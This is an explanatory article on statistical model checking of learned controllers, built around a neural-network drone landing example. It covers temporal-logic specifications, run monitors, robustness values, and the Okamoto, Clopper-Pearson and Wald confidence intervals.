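# Statistical model checking of neural networks and stochastic learned systems

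## What statistical model checking is

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system with random behaviour meets a precise requirement. An engineer runs the system many times, usually in simulation, and a program checks each run against the requirement. The fraction of runs that pass estimates the probability that a new run will pass, and standard statistical methods bound the error. *A survey of statistical model checking* (Agha and Palmskog, 2018) gives a typical requirement from communications, that the probability of a queue holding more than five messages within some time limit must be less than 0.01. Engineers simulated such systems long before the method had a name, but seldom checked the simulations against a formal specification.

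The engineer only needs to run the system, so the method works on neural networks far too large to analyse exhaustively.

### A drone that has to land

Suppose a neural network controls a small drone, reading the sensors and setting the thrust of the motors several times a second. Engineers test landings in a simulator that draws the starting position, height and speed from a fixed distribution, varies the wind at random during the descent and adds random noise to every sensor reading. A landing succeeds if the drone touches down on its pad within 60 seconds, upright and below a set vertical speed. The buyer requires a success probability of at least 0.99.

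A run, or trace, is one random execution of the system, recorded as a sequence of states. Here it is one simulated landing, recorded as the drone's position, speed and tilt at each time step. The property is a statement that a run either satisfies or violates, and the monitor is the program that reads the run and returns the verdict. Without the 60-second limit, the monitor would never return a verdict on a drone that hovered forever. For this reason, *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) takes properties that a finite run can settle as the basic case.

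The simulator draws a starting state and steps the drone forward until it touches down or the time runs out. The monitor marks the run 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, and the program updates its counts of runs and successes. The simulator then starts again with fresh random numbers. After n runs with s successes, the estimate is s/n.

Each run amounts to a toss of a biased coin. The outcome of a given landing is unpredictable, but the probability of success is the same every time because the network, the simulator and the distributions of wind, noise and starting states do not change. This probability, called the satisfaction probability p, is unknown, and the runs are the only evidence about it.

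Jiang and Yang (2026) study almost exactly this situation in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*. They count a simulated landing as safe only if touchdown position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch all fall within limits and both landing legs make contact. They treat the landings as independent tosses of one coin, which is reasonable when every run gets its own random starting state, disturbances and seed, but not when the testers choose the next starting state based on the last crash. Jiang and Yang also stress that p depends on the operating conditions. A drone that lands safely 995 times in 1,000 in light wind may do much worse in a gale, so a success probability means little without the wind conditions it applies to.

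The estimate alone is not enough, because it doesn't reflect the number of trials. Jiang and Yang point out that ten successes in ten landings and 200 in 200 both give a success rate of 1. But a drone with a p of 0.9 would land successfully ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and almost never 200 times in a row. Even 200 straight successes are weak evidence for this buyer, because a drone just short of the 0.99 requirement would achieve them about 13% of the time.

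The estimate therefore comes with two numbers, a half-width and a confidence level. The half-width, ε, is how far the estimate may lie from p. If the estimate is 0.97 and the half-width is 0.01, the engineers report that p lies between 0.96 and 0.98. The confidence level, 1 − δ, is how often such reports must be right over repeated use. If the engineers repeated the process 1,000 times at 95% confidence, they should expect about 950 or more of their intervals to contain p, but they could not tell whether any particular interval did. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes at most 9,701 runs with an exact formula and 18,445 with a cruder one that many tools use.

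### How large is p, and is it large enough?

The drone's buyer could ask how large p is and get an estimate with a half-width. The buyer could also ask only whether p is at least 0.99 and get a yes or a no, with a limit on the probability of each kind of mistake. Here 0.99 is the threshold, θ, the lowest probability the buyer will accept. Legay, Lukina and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical model checking*, call the first approach quantitative and the second qualitative, and date the field to 2002.

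Younes and Simmons addressed the yes-or-no question first, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002). They wanted to check systems with timing so complex that calculating the answer was impractical or no method for it existed, so they generated sample runs and applied hypothesis testing. The user sets two error limits: α, the largest acceptable probability of rejecting a property that holds, and β, the largest acceptable probability of accepting one that does not. For the drone, the first error means grounding a machine that meets the requirement and the second means flying an unsafe one, so a cautious buyer would set β lower than α. Younes and Simmons used Abraham Wald's sequential test to decide after every run whether there was enough evidence to stop.

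*Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004) uses estimation instead. Its algorithm is the loop described above, and ε and δ alone determine the number of runs, so the user knows it in advance. With Younes and Simmons's sequential test, the user can't know this number in advance because it depends on the outcomes of the runs.

In exchange, a sequential test can need very few runs. If the drone crashes in three of its first 20 runs, that is strong evidence that p is below 0.99, because a drone with a p of 0.99 would do that badly in only about one in 1,000 sets of 20 runs. The test needs more runs as p gets closer to θ. When the two are almost equal, no practical number of runs can separate them, so the test has to leave a narrow band around θ in which its error limits do not apply.

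An interval can also answer the threshold question if it is narrow enough. Under the rule Budde and colleagues describe, the answer is yes if the whole interval lies above the threshold, no if it lies below, and "unknown" if the threshold falls inside. An interval from 0.992 to 0.998 would satisfy the drone's buyer. An estimate of 0.995 with a half-width of 0.01 would not, because p could be as low as 0.985. That half-width is too coarse for a threshold only 0.01 below certainty.

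### Markov chains and schedulers

Most of the theory describes random systems in terms of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a system whose next state comes at random from a distribution that the current state fixes. The drone with its network in control is one, provided that "state" covers everything that bears on the future, such as the present strength of a gust. (Textbook definitions often require a finite or countable set of states, and a drone's position varies continuously, but the idea carries over.)

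A Markov decision process, or MDP, also contains choices. In each state an action is chosen, and the next state then comes at random. Removing the network from the drone leaves an MDP whose actions are the possible thrust settings. A scheduler, or policy, is a rule for choosing the actions. The network is such a rule, so putting it back turns the MDP into a Markov chain again. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definitions, in which a scheduler's choice may depend on the whole history of the run, including the latest state.

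The distinction is crucial for sampling because a drone whose thrust is left open has no single p, only a different p for each way of flying it. A simulator cannot generate random runs until someone specifies how the thrust is chosen. Legay and Delahaye therefore warn against using the method on models that mix random behaviour with unresolved choices. They do not require the Markov property, so a system's next step may depend on its distant past, unless one probability statement is nested inside another.

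### Exhaustive and worst-case verification

Two other families of methods promise firmer answers than sampling does, and each needs more to work with.

| Method | Question about the drone | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model checking | How often does it land safely? | A simulator that produces runs, and a monitor | An estimate of p with ε and δ, or a yes or no with limits on error |
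| Exhaustive probabilistic model checking | How often does it land safely? | Every state and every transition probability | p up to a set numerical precision, or a yes or no |
| Worst-case neural network verification | Can any permitted input produce a forbidden output? | The network itself, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit | A proof, a counterexample or no answer |

Exhaustive probabilistic model checking goes back to the 1980s. The software builds the complete table of transitions and solves a system of equations for p, so there is no sampling error. For an MDP, it can also find the highest or lowest p over all schedulers, which plain sampling cannot do. It can handle large models. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) cites an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10 billion states.

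The problem is that the number of states grows quickly. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. A small version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states, and the full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has about 22,500.

Hérault and colleagues measured the effect of this growth by comparing their sampler with PRISM, an exhaustive checker, on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which neighbours at a round table must share forks without bringing the meal to a halt. With three philosophers the model had 770 states, and PRISM took 0.4 seconds while the sampler took 35. With 25 philosophers there were about 10²⁴ states, and PRISM took 41 minutes while the sampler took nine. PRISM ran out of memory at 30 philosophers, but the sampler handled 100 in 2 hours 20 minutes. The tests ran on a 2004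 workstation with 512 MB of memory, so the crossover point would be different today, but the number of states still multiplies with each added philosopher, and a faster machine would only delay the problem. The small cases also show that sampling is a poor choice when the exact calculation is easy. Hérault and colleagues had asked for a half-width of 0.01 and an error probability of one in 10 billion, which by their formula takes nearly 950,000 runs even for three philosophers. PRISM has since added a sampler, and *Statistical Model Checking*, a page of its manual, recommends sampling for very large models on which the normal method is infeasible.

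The drone is a clear case for sampling. Jiang and Yang's simplified two-dimensional lander needs six numbers to describe its state. If an engineer divided each into 100 steps to get a finite model, the model would have 10¹² states even without wind, and the result would describe only an approximation of the drone. A full three-dimensional model needs twelve numbers.

Exhaustive checking is still feasible for some neural systems. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies it to a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, that writes plans one operation at a time. It unrolls this generation into a Markov chain and checks the chain with PRISM. Among other things, this measures the probability the network gives to low-confidence alternatives that a test set would miss if the network always chose its most likely next operation.

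Worst-case verification of neural networks does not use probability. A typical task is to prove that no change to an image smaller than a given size will alter a classifier's answer. Developers compare their tools at an annual competition. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the seventh edition, held in 2026, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

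A worst-case proof is a stronger result than any estimate of p, because it holds for every permitted input, however the inputs are distributed. But a worst-case check determines only whether any permitted input causes a failure, not how often failures occur. If one permitted gust in a million flips the drone, the drone fails the check, although p may be far above 0.99. A buyer who accepts one failed landing in 100 therefore can't use that result to decide whether the drone is reliable enough.

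The competition's tasks also cover only one network input at a time, not a whole landing. A controller that acts ten times a second makes up to 600 decisions in a 60-second descent, with the drone's physics acting between each decision and the next. Some tools do analyse the whole loop, and worst-case verification has been tried on small aircraft. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) applied it to centimetre-scale gliders that imitate a winged seed. The paper found that special training made the neural controllers more robust, but that the training methods were "limited in scope and usefulness". Even within the competition, one entrant, NNV, falls back on a statistical technique for larger networks and then gives only probabilistic guarantees.

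### Sampling a black box

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons why full verification of systems with learned parts has proved intractable. The internals of learned components are hard to reason about, real environments are hard to model in a form that proof tools accept, and a little retraining can invalidate all the earlier analysis. The paper presents statistical model checking as an alternative that gives a weaker guarantee.

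It deals well with the first two difficulties. The simulator passes sensor readings to the network and receives a thrust setting, and the procedure doesn't depend on the number of layers or the values of the weights. The environment can be any program that produces random wind. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes an early version of this approach, deep statistical model checking, in which the network serves as an oracle that picks each action in an MDP. Only the network is a black box in that version, so the engineers still need an executable model of the task.

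Retraining remains a problem. A new set of weights means a new p, and landings by the old network are not evidence about it.

Memory use is small and constant. The program has to hold the current state, whatever the monitor needs to remember and the two counts, and it can discard each run once the monitor has judged it. Budde and colleagues contrast this with a variant that learns the system's transition probabilities from samples, for which memory grows with the square of the number of states. For a drone with 10¹² gridded states that would be hopeless. (In older work, including Legay and Delahaye's, "black box" can have a narrower meaning: a fixed set of recorded runs to which nobody can add.)

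Because the runs are independent, they can also be split across many computers and run in parallel. Hérault and colleagues halved their computing time whenever they doubled the number of machines.

A large network does affect the time per run. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes a simulated population in which a large language model controls one agent. It estimates the average share of agents that are happy at each step, using the same sampling tool and settings with and without the language model. Both versions needed 20 simulations, which took about two seconds in total without the language model and 8,917 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours, with it. At that speed, the 9,701 runs needed for a half-width of 0.01 would take about 50 days on one machine.

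## Stating the property and checking it on a run

The drone's buyer wants it to touch down on its pad within 60 seconds, upright and below a set vertical speed. A monitor needs numerical limits, for example that the drone's centre is within 0.5 metres of the middle of the pad, its downward speed is at most 1 metre a second and its tilt is at most 10 degrees. The buyer also has to decide when these limits apply. If they must hold at the first contact with the ground, a hard landing fails, but if they only have to hold at some moment before the deadline, a drone that slams into the pad and comes to rest upright passes. A formula in temporal logic removes this ambiguity in the English sentence.

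### From requirement to formula

Bounded linear temporal logic (BLTL) treats a run as a sequence of states with times attached. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the legs are touching the ground". The words "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine them, and one operator, until, deals with time. The formula φ U≤T ψ is true of a run if ψ becomes true within T and φ holds in every state before that. T can be an amount of time or a number of states, according to *Dependability Analysis of Control Systems using SystemC and Statistical Model Checking* (2015), which derives the other two time operators from until:

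- Eventually: F≤T ψ is short for true U≤T ψ, so ψ holds at some point within T.
- Always: G≤T φ is short for ¬F≤T ¬φ, so φ never fails within T.

The formula describes a single run, and the required probability is specified separately. In *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013) give the example of an engine whose ignition must succeed within one millisecond with probability at least 0.99. The formula is ignition within one millisecond, and the threshold θ is 0.99.

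Signal temporal logic (STL) suits a drone better, because its smallest parts are comparisons between measured quantities and numbers. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced it. Each time operator has an interval, so F[5,10] covers the period from 5 to 10 seconds from now. Operators can also nest, as in the paper's example that whenever a trigger rises, the size of a signal x must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In STL this is G(trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1), where the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right".

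For the drone, let d be the distance from the middle of the pad in metres, v the downward speed in metres a second and a the tilt in degrees. An obvious first attempt is:

F[0,60] (contact ∧ d ≤ 0.5 ∧ v ≤ 1 ∧ a ≤ 10)

This has the flaw described above. A drone that hits the pad at 3 metres a second and then lies still satisfies the formula a moment after the crash. Until removes the flaw:

¬contact U[0,60] (contact ∧ d ≤ 0.5 ∧ v ≤ 1 ∧ a ≤ 10)

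Now the drone has to stay out of contact until the moment when all the limits hold, so only the first touch counts.

Even this formula depends on how until is defined, which varies between papers. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) requires the left side of until to hold only before the moment the right side holds. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) also requires the left side to hold at that moment. Under the second definition no landing could pass, because the drone would have to be in contact and out of contact at once. A few hand-made runs, including a perfect landing and a hard one, would expose both this problem and the flaw in the first attempt.

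Engineers can use tools to produce formulas instead of writing them by hand. Tumova and colleagues list tools that accept structured English or learn a formula from examples of good and bad behaviour, and they note growing interest in using language models to translate natural language into formulas. Translation does not remove the ambiguity of the original sentence, so *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a method meant to preserve it in the output instead of silently picking one reading.

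### Checking a landing

Here are the last five samples of a simulated drone landing, recorded ten times a second. The drone was in the air in every earlier sample.

| Time (s) | Contact | Distance d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | Tilt a (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.7 | no | 0.42 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 41.8 | no | 0.40 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 41.9 | no | 0.38 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 42.0 | yes | 0.36 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 42.1 | yes | 0.36 | 0.0 | 1 |

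The monitor reads the samples in order. Up to 41.9 seconds there is no contact and the deadline has not passed, so it has no verdict. The excessive speed at 41.7 and 41.8 does not matter, because the limits apply only at touchdown. At 42.0 the monitor detects contact, checks the three limits, finds that all hold, and returns 1 without using the last sample.

STL can also give a robustness value, a number that measures the margin by which the formula holds or fails. The table gives the rules for both the true-or-false result and the robustness value, following *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which describes a monitoring tool.

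| Formula | True now if | Robustness now |
|---|---|---|
| v ≤ 1 | the speed is at most 1 | 1 − v |
| ¬φ | φ is false | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true | the smaller of the two values |
| F[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time in the window | the highest value of φ in the window |
| G[a,b] φ | φ is true throughout the window | the lowest value of φ in the window |
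| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some time in the window, and φ at every time before it | for each time in the window, take the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before; the highest result counts |

The simplest case is a single limit. Yamaguchi and colleagues show two signals with the requirement that each always stay at or below 1.1. One peaks 0.048 below the limit, so its robustness is +0.048, while the other exceeds the limit by 0.198, so its robustness is −0.198.

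The drone's three limits have different units, so we divide each margin by its limit. At 42.0 seconds the distance margin is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.5 = 0.28, the speed margin is 0.20 and the tilt margin is 0.60. Contact is either true or false, so it scores plus or minus infinity. Every time before 42.0 seconds scores minus infinity because the drone has not yet made contact, and every later time does because it already has. The run's score is therefore the smallest margin at 42.0 seconds, which is the speed margin of 0.20. This is positive, so the landing passed.

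If the drone had touched down at 1.5 metres a second, the robustness would be −0.50. The faulty first formula would still give +0.28, from the sample at 42.1, when the drone is at rest.

Donzé and colleagues prove that the sign of a nonzero robustness value matches the yes-or-no verdict. They also prove that if a run satisfies the formula, so does any other run whose signals always differ from the first run's by less than the robustness value. A landing that makes contact at the same time as this one, and whose scaled readings all differ from this one's by less than 0.20, would therefore also pass. Both results also hold with the until rule in the table. Donzé and colleagues' algorithm takes time proportional to the number of samples, so it adds little to the time a simulation takes.

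The choice of units changes the size of the number but not the verdict. Without scaling, the margins would be 0.14 metres, 0.2 metres a second and 6 degrees, and distance would look like the tightest limit. If distance were measured in centimetres, its margin would be 14 and speed would be the tightest again.

Basic statistical model checking uses only the verdict, since p is the probability of a pass, not the average margin. But a thousand passes with robustness near 0.01 would give engineers a reason to look at the controller again, even though they count the same as a thousand passes with large margins. Other methods, such as the one in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023), use the robustness values themselves.

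### Monitors as automata

An automaton is a machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them. The landing monitor needs a clock and three states: undecided, passed and failed. It starts in "undecided". On first contact, it moves to "passed" if the limits hold and to "failed" if they do not. It also moves to "failed" if the clock passes 60 seconds without contact. It never leaves "passed" or "failed", so the simulator can stop as soon as the monitor reaches either one, which is after five seconds of simulated flight if the drone crashes then.

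Whether a monitor can stop early depends on the property. "The tilt never exceeds 45 degrees" is a safety property, so every violation shows up in some finite part of the run and nothing later can undo it. Its automaton has a "failed" state that it can never leave. "The legs touch the ground at some point" is a co-safety property, so a finite part of the run can prove success, and its automaton has a "passed" state that it can never leave. Lindemann and colleagues give the general rule that a monitor can decide on a partial run only if every possible continuation satisfies the property or every one violates it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

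Software can build these machines from formulas. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) cites proofs that every formula in metric interval temporal logic translates into an automaton with clocks, and that STL formulas translate into a similar machine. Metric interval temporal logic is a relative of STL that uses propositions instead of numerical comparisons. Mamouras, Chattopadhyay and Wang build monitors for the related metric temporal logic piece by piece, using the same construction for verdicts and robustness values.

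### Why the time limit matters

A bounded formula can be checked on a run of fixed length, and Yamaguchi and colleagues give a rule for calculating that length. A plain comparison needs only the present moment. Negating a formula doesn't change the length it needs, and joining formulas with "and" or "or" requires the longest of their lengths. A time operator adds the end of its window to the length needed by the formula inside it. The landing formula therefore needs 60 seconds, and the part of Maler and Ničković's example that follows a trigger needs 600 + 300 = 900 time units.

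A finite run can confirm an unlimited "eventually" but never refute it, so a drone that hovered forever would never get a verdict. A run can refute an unlimited "always" but never confirm it. Some formulas can be neither confirmed nor refuted by a finite run, such as GF charger, which requires a patrol drone to return to its charger again and again forever. A drone that has returned 100 times may never return again, and one that has been away for a week may be about to come back.

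The easy option is to cap the length of each run and count undecided runs as false. Arora and Rao (2019), in *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until*, warn that this can reduce accuracy. The usual confidence interval half-width does not include this error. If 3% of runs would have succeeded after the cap, the estimate converges to a value 0.03 too low, and extra runs only narrow the interval around that value.

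A sounder approach is to stop a run when it can no longer succeed, but this takes some knowledge of the system. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, show why with a small Markov chain. A run is supposed to reach a goal state, but it enters two other states and moves back and forth between them. If there is no exit, the run has failed, and the chain's probability of success is 0.5. If there is a very rare exit to the goal, the run will eventually take it, and the probability is 1. Watching the run for longer cannot rule out such an exit, because its probability is unknown and could be arbitrarily small.

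A known lower limit on the transition probabilities solves the problem. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If a state has an exit, the chance of visiting the state 500 times without taking it is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%. Once the run has visited both states about 500 times without leaving, the monitor can report with 99% confidence that the run is stuck. A run may pass through several sets of states that look inescapable before it reaches one that is, so Daca and colleagues' algorithm requires more visits each time a new candidate appears.

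Earlier methods needed more information. One used the number of states as well as the smallest probability, and its required run length grew exponentially with the number of states. Others needed either a complete map of the transitions or the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which Daca and colleagues describe as no easier to compute than the answer itself. Arora and Rao's later algorithm also needs the complete map. When a run enters a region from which it can reach only a few states, the program solves that region exactly and uses the resulting probability instead of simulating further.

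Detection during the run requires the program to store the states it has visited. Budde and colleagues point out that these can include every state in the model, so the method loses its small, constant memory use. Part of the error budget δ also has to cover mistaken detections. Budde and colleagues' tool takes a shortcut that works for most standard models, in which every inescapable set relevant to reaching a goal consists of a single state.

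None of this helps with the drone. Its position and speed vary continuously, so it practically never returns to exactly the same state, and there is no useful lower limit on the probability of a particular next state. The practical solution is to put a deadline in the formula, which the buyer probably wants anyway because battery life is limited.

### Properties that compare runs

Some requirements are about how runs differ from each other. The buyer might want two drones with slightly different motors to rarely land more than five seconds apart. No single landing can satisfy or violate this requirement, because it is a hyperproperty, meaning a property of several runs together.

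Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019) extend STL to such cases in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their formulas label each comparison with the run it refers to. For the two drones, "neither has landed" must hold until one lands and the other follows within five seconds:

(¬contact₁ ∧ ¬contact₂) U ((contact₁ ∧ F[0,5] contact₂) ∨ (contact₂ ∧ F[0,5] contact₁))

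The program estimates the probability of this by simulating two independent landings, checking the formula on the pair and recording a 1 or 0. It then discards both runs and draws a new pair. The outcomes of n pairs are again n tosses of one coin, so the statistics for single runs still apply, but n outcomes now require 2n simulations. Reusing one landing in many pairs would save time, but the outcomes would no longer be independent. The motors must also vary at random between runs. If both runs in a pair shared the same wind, the property would measure the effect of the motors alone, which is a different quantity with a different p.

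Wang and colleagues tested this kind of sensitivity on a Toyota engine model. They varied the engine speed at random around 2,500 revolutions a minute and compared how long the air-fuel mixture took to return to within 5% of its target. They found that two runs differed by at most 0.20 seconds with probability above 0.99, but that this was not true for 0.15 seconds. With the error limit at 1%, the first result took 460 samples on average and the second took 97.

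They also tested fairness in a network where 25 front-end servers passed each request to whichever of 20 back-end servers had the shortest queue. A first run gave the time at which the first back-end server became overloaded. Further runs estimated how often the second server became overloaded much earlier than that, and how often much later. The two probabilities had to differ by less than 0.1 for at least 90% of first runs. The network passed when "much" meant more than 5 time units and failed when it meant more than 0.1. This test puts one probability inside another, which makes its errors harder to control.

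### What else to fix

A formula does not determine p until the engineers also specify what they are sampling.

| What to fix | A choice for the drone | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Random height, position and speed from stated ranges | Easier starts raise p |
| Disturbances | Wind and sensor noise from stated distributions | Lighter wind raises p |
| Sampling rate | 100 samples a second | The monitor misses events between samples |
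| Run length | Until a verdict, or 60 seconds | Shorter runs may end undecided |
| Timed-out runs | Failures | Hovering drones count as safe landings |
| Random seeds | A fresh, independent seed for each run | Copies of old runs count as new evidence |

The starting states need a distribution, not just a range, because p is an average over them. In the formal model of Zuliani and colleagues, every run begins in one fixed state, and a random first step produces the actual starting state.

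The landing in the table above had ten samples a second, which is too few. A drone falling at 3 metres a second covers 30 centimetres between samples, so it can hit the pad and stop before the next one. That sample shows contact at zero speed, so the monitor passes the run despite the crash. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the discrete-time version of STL evaluates a formula only at the sampled instants. Donzé and colleagues draw straight lines between samples instead, but that would not recover the unrecorded impact speed.

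Splitting runs across machines can produce duplicates if the machines share a seed. If ten machines each simulate the same 1,000 landings from the same default seed, the program counts 10,000 runs but has only 1,000 distinct ones, so it reports an interval about a third as wide as the evidence supports.

The treatment of timeouts can reverse the answer even when the statistics are correct, because it changes the property being checked. Suppose that the drone lands within the limits in 9,850 of 10,000 independent runs, lands badly in 40, and is still in the air after 60 seconds in the other 110. The landing formula counts those 110 runs as failures, so the estimate is 0.985, with a 95% interval from about 0.982 to 0.987, and the drone misses the buyer's threshold of 0.99. If timeouts count as successes, the estimate is 0.996, with an interval from about 0.995 to 0.997, and the same drone passes.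 Leaving the 110 runs out gives 9,850 out of 9,890, which is also about 0.996.

The requirement "if the drone touches down, it does so within the limits" counts timeouts as successes, even if nobody explicitly chose to, because a drone that never lands satisfies it automatically. Yamaguchi and colleagues discuss the same problem with a rule that every request must receive a grant within five time units, which a run without any requests satisfies. They describe an extension of STL that separates inputs from outputs and flags requirements satisfied in this way with an infinite robustness value.

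If the simulator fails and stops a run before the deadline, the engineers can't tell whether that run satisfies the formula. They can calculate the result twice, counting all such runs first as failures and then as successes. If the drone clears 0.99 only when these runs count as successes, the engineers need to repair the simulator before they can claim that the drone meets the requirement.

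## Estimating a probability from a fixed number of runs

Once the engineers have settled the formula and the sampling, they run n landings and count s successes. A statistical method turns these counts into an interval for p, and the choice of method can matter more than the number of runs. After 1,000 landings without a failure, one standard method bounds the drone's failure probability at 0.043 and another at 0.0037, both with 95% confidence. Only the second bound would satisfy a buyer who wants p to be at least 0.99.

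Both methods are sound, which means that their coverage is at least 1 − δ for every value of p. The guarantee has to hold for every value because the true value is unknown. It depends on the engineers choosing n before they start. If they check the interval after every run and stop when it looks good, the coverage can fall below 1 − δ.

### The Okamoto bound

In 1959 Okamoto proved a limit on the probability that the estimate p̂ = s/n is too high by ε or more:

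P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The proof takes four steps.

1. Let X₁ to Xₙ be the outcomes of the runs, each 1 or 0, and pick any positive number t. The estimate is too high by at least ε exactly when e^(t·Σ(Xᵢ − p)) is at least e^(tnε).
2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. The probability of an error this large is therefore at most e^(−tnε) times the mean of the exponential on the left in step 1.
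3. The runs are independent, so this mean is a product of n equal factors, one for each run. Each factor is at most e^(t²/8), whatever p is, because an outcome can only vary between 0 and 1.
4. The result is a limit of e^(nt²/8 − tnε). It is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

The same argument limits the probability that the estimate is too low. The two together must not exceed δ, so 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, and solving for n gives

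n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence and a half-width of 0.01, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.689, and dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. Precision is expensive, because halving ε quadruples n. Confidence is cheap by comparison. Cutting δ from 0.05 to one in 10 billion raises the number only to about 119,000. (The formula that Hérault and colleagues used for the dining philosophers, 4 ln(2/δ)/ε², asks for eight times as many.)

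### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method uses the exact binomial distribution. Its confidence interval contains every value of p under which the observed result would not be too surprising.

Suppose 995 of 1,000 landings succeed. If p were 0.98, there would be about 20 failures on average, and the probability of five or fewer would be less than one in 10,000. That probability rises with p and reaches 0.025 at 0.9884, which is the lower limit of the 95% interval. The upper limit is 0.9984, where the probability of five or more failures has dropped to 0.025. With this interval, the buyer still can't tell whether the drone meets the requirement.

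In general, the lower limit is the value of p at which s or more successes have probability δ/2, and the upper limit is the value at which s or fewer do. Software does not have to search for them, because both are quantiles of a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. If B(x; a, b) is the value below which a Beta(a, b) variable falls with probability x, the interval is

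[ B(δ/2; s, n − s + 1), B(1 − δ/2; s + 1, n − s) ]

The lower limit is 0 if every run fails, and the upper limit is 1 if every run succeeds.

The lower limit lies above the true p only if s is so high that a result at least that high had a probability below δ/2. These results form one tail of the distribution, so their total probability is also below δ/2. The same holds for the upper limit, so the interval misses p with probability below δ. The coverage is usually somewhat higher than 1 − δ, because s is a whole number and the probability of each tail is rarely exactly δ/2.

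The width of this interval depends on s, which the engineers do not know in advance. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves that the interval is widest when half the runs succeed. A program can therefore search for the smallest n that makes the interval narrow enough in that case, and that n is enough for any result. For a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this n is 9,701.

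| Successes | Okamoto, 95% | Clopper-Pearson, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 0.457 to 0.543 | 0.469 to 0.531 |
| 995 of 1,000 | 0.952 to 1 | 0.988 to 0.998 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.957 to 1 | 0.9963 to 1 |
| 9,950 of 10,000 | 0.981 to 1 | 0.993 to 0.996 |

In the last row, the Clopper-Pearson interval lies entirely above 0.99, so the drone passes. The Okamoto interval from the same 10,000 landings includes 0.99, so it is inconclusive.

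### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap exists even for a fair coin, because the Okamoto bound is an upper limit on the probability of a large error and the true probability is lower. With 18,445 tosses of a fair coin, the estimate is wrong by more than 0.01 only about 0.7% of the time, so the engineers used enough runs for more than 99% confidence when they had asked for 95%.

The rest comes from step 3 of the proof, which uses one limit for every p. A coin's outcomes vary most when p is 0.5. Their variance, p(1 − p), is 0.25 there and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, but the Okamoto half-width is the same in both cases.

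The two limits differ most when no run fails. If q is the failure probability, n runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The Clopper-Pearson limit is the q that makes this 0.025, which is about 3.69/n. The Okamoto limit is about 1.36/√n. Ten times as many runs without a failure therefore cut the first limit by a factor of ten and the second by a factor of about three. After 1,000 landings without a failure, the Clopper-Pearson limit for the drone is 0.0037 and the Okamoto limit is 0.043. The drone would need about 136,000 such landings to bring the Okamoto limit down to 0.0037.

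Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval and advise against using the Okamoto bound to estimate probabilities. The bound's one advantage is that it is easy to calculate by hand.

### Intervals that fall short of their stated coverage

Most introductory textbooks teach a third method, the Wald interval. It treats the estimate as normally distributed, which at 95% confidence gives

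p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If every landing succeeds, p̂ is 1 and the Wald interval's half-width is zero, so the interval would put the drone's success probability at exactly 1, even after only ten landings.

The interval can also be unreliable when some runs fail. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its coverage for an event with a probability of 0.005. At a nominal 95%, the coverage climbs slowly to 0.945 at 591 runs and then drops to 0.792 at 592. When exactly one landing fails, the upper limit on the failure probability is just above 0.005 for 591 landings but just below it for 592, so the interval no longer contains the true value. Exactly one failure happens about 15% of the time, so the coverage falls by about 15 percentage points. In those cases, the engineers would believe that the drone is safer than it is.

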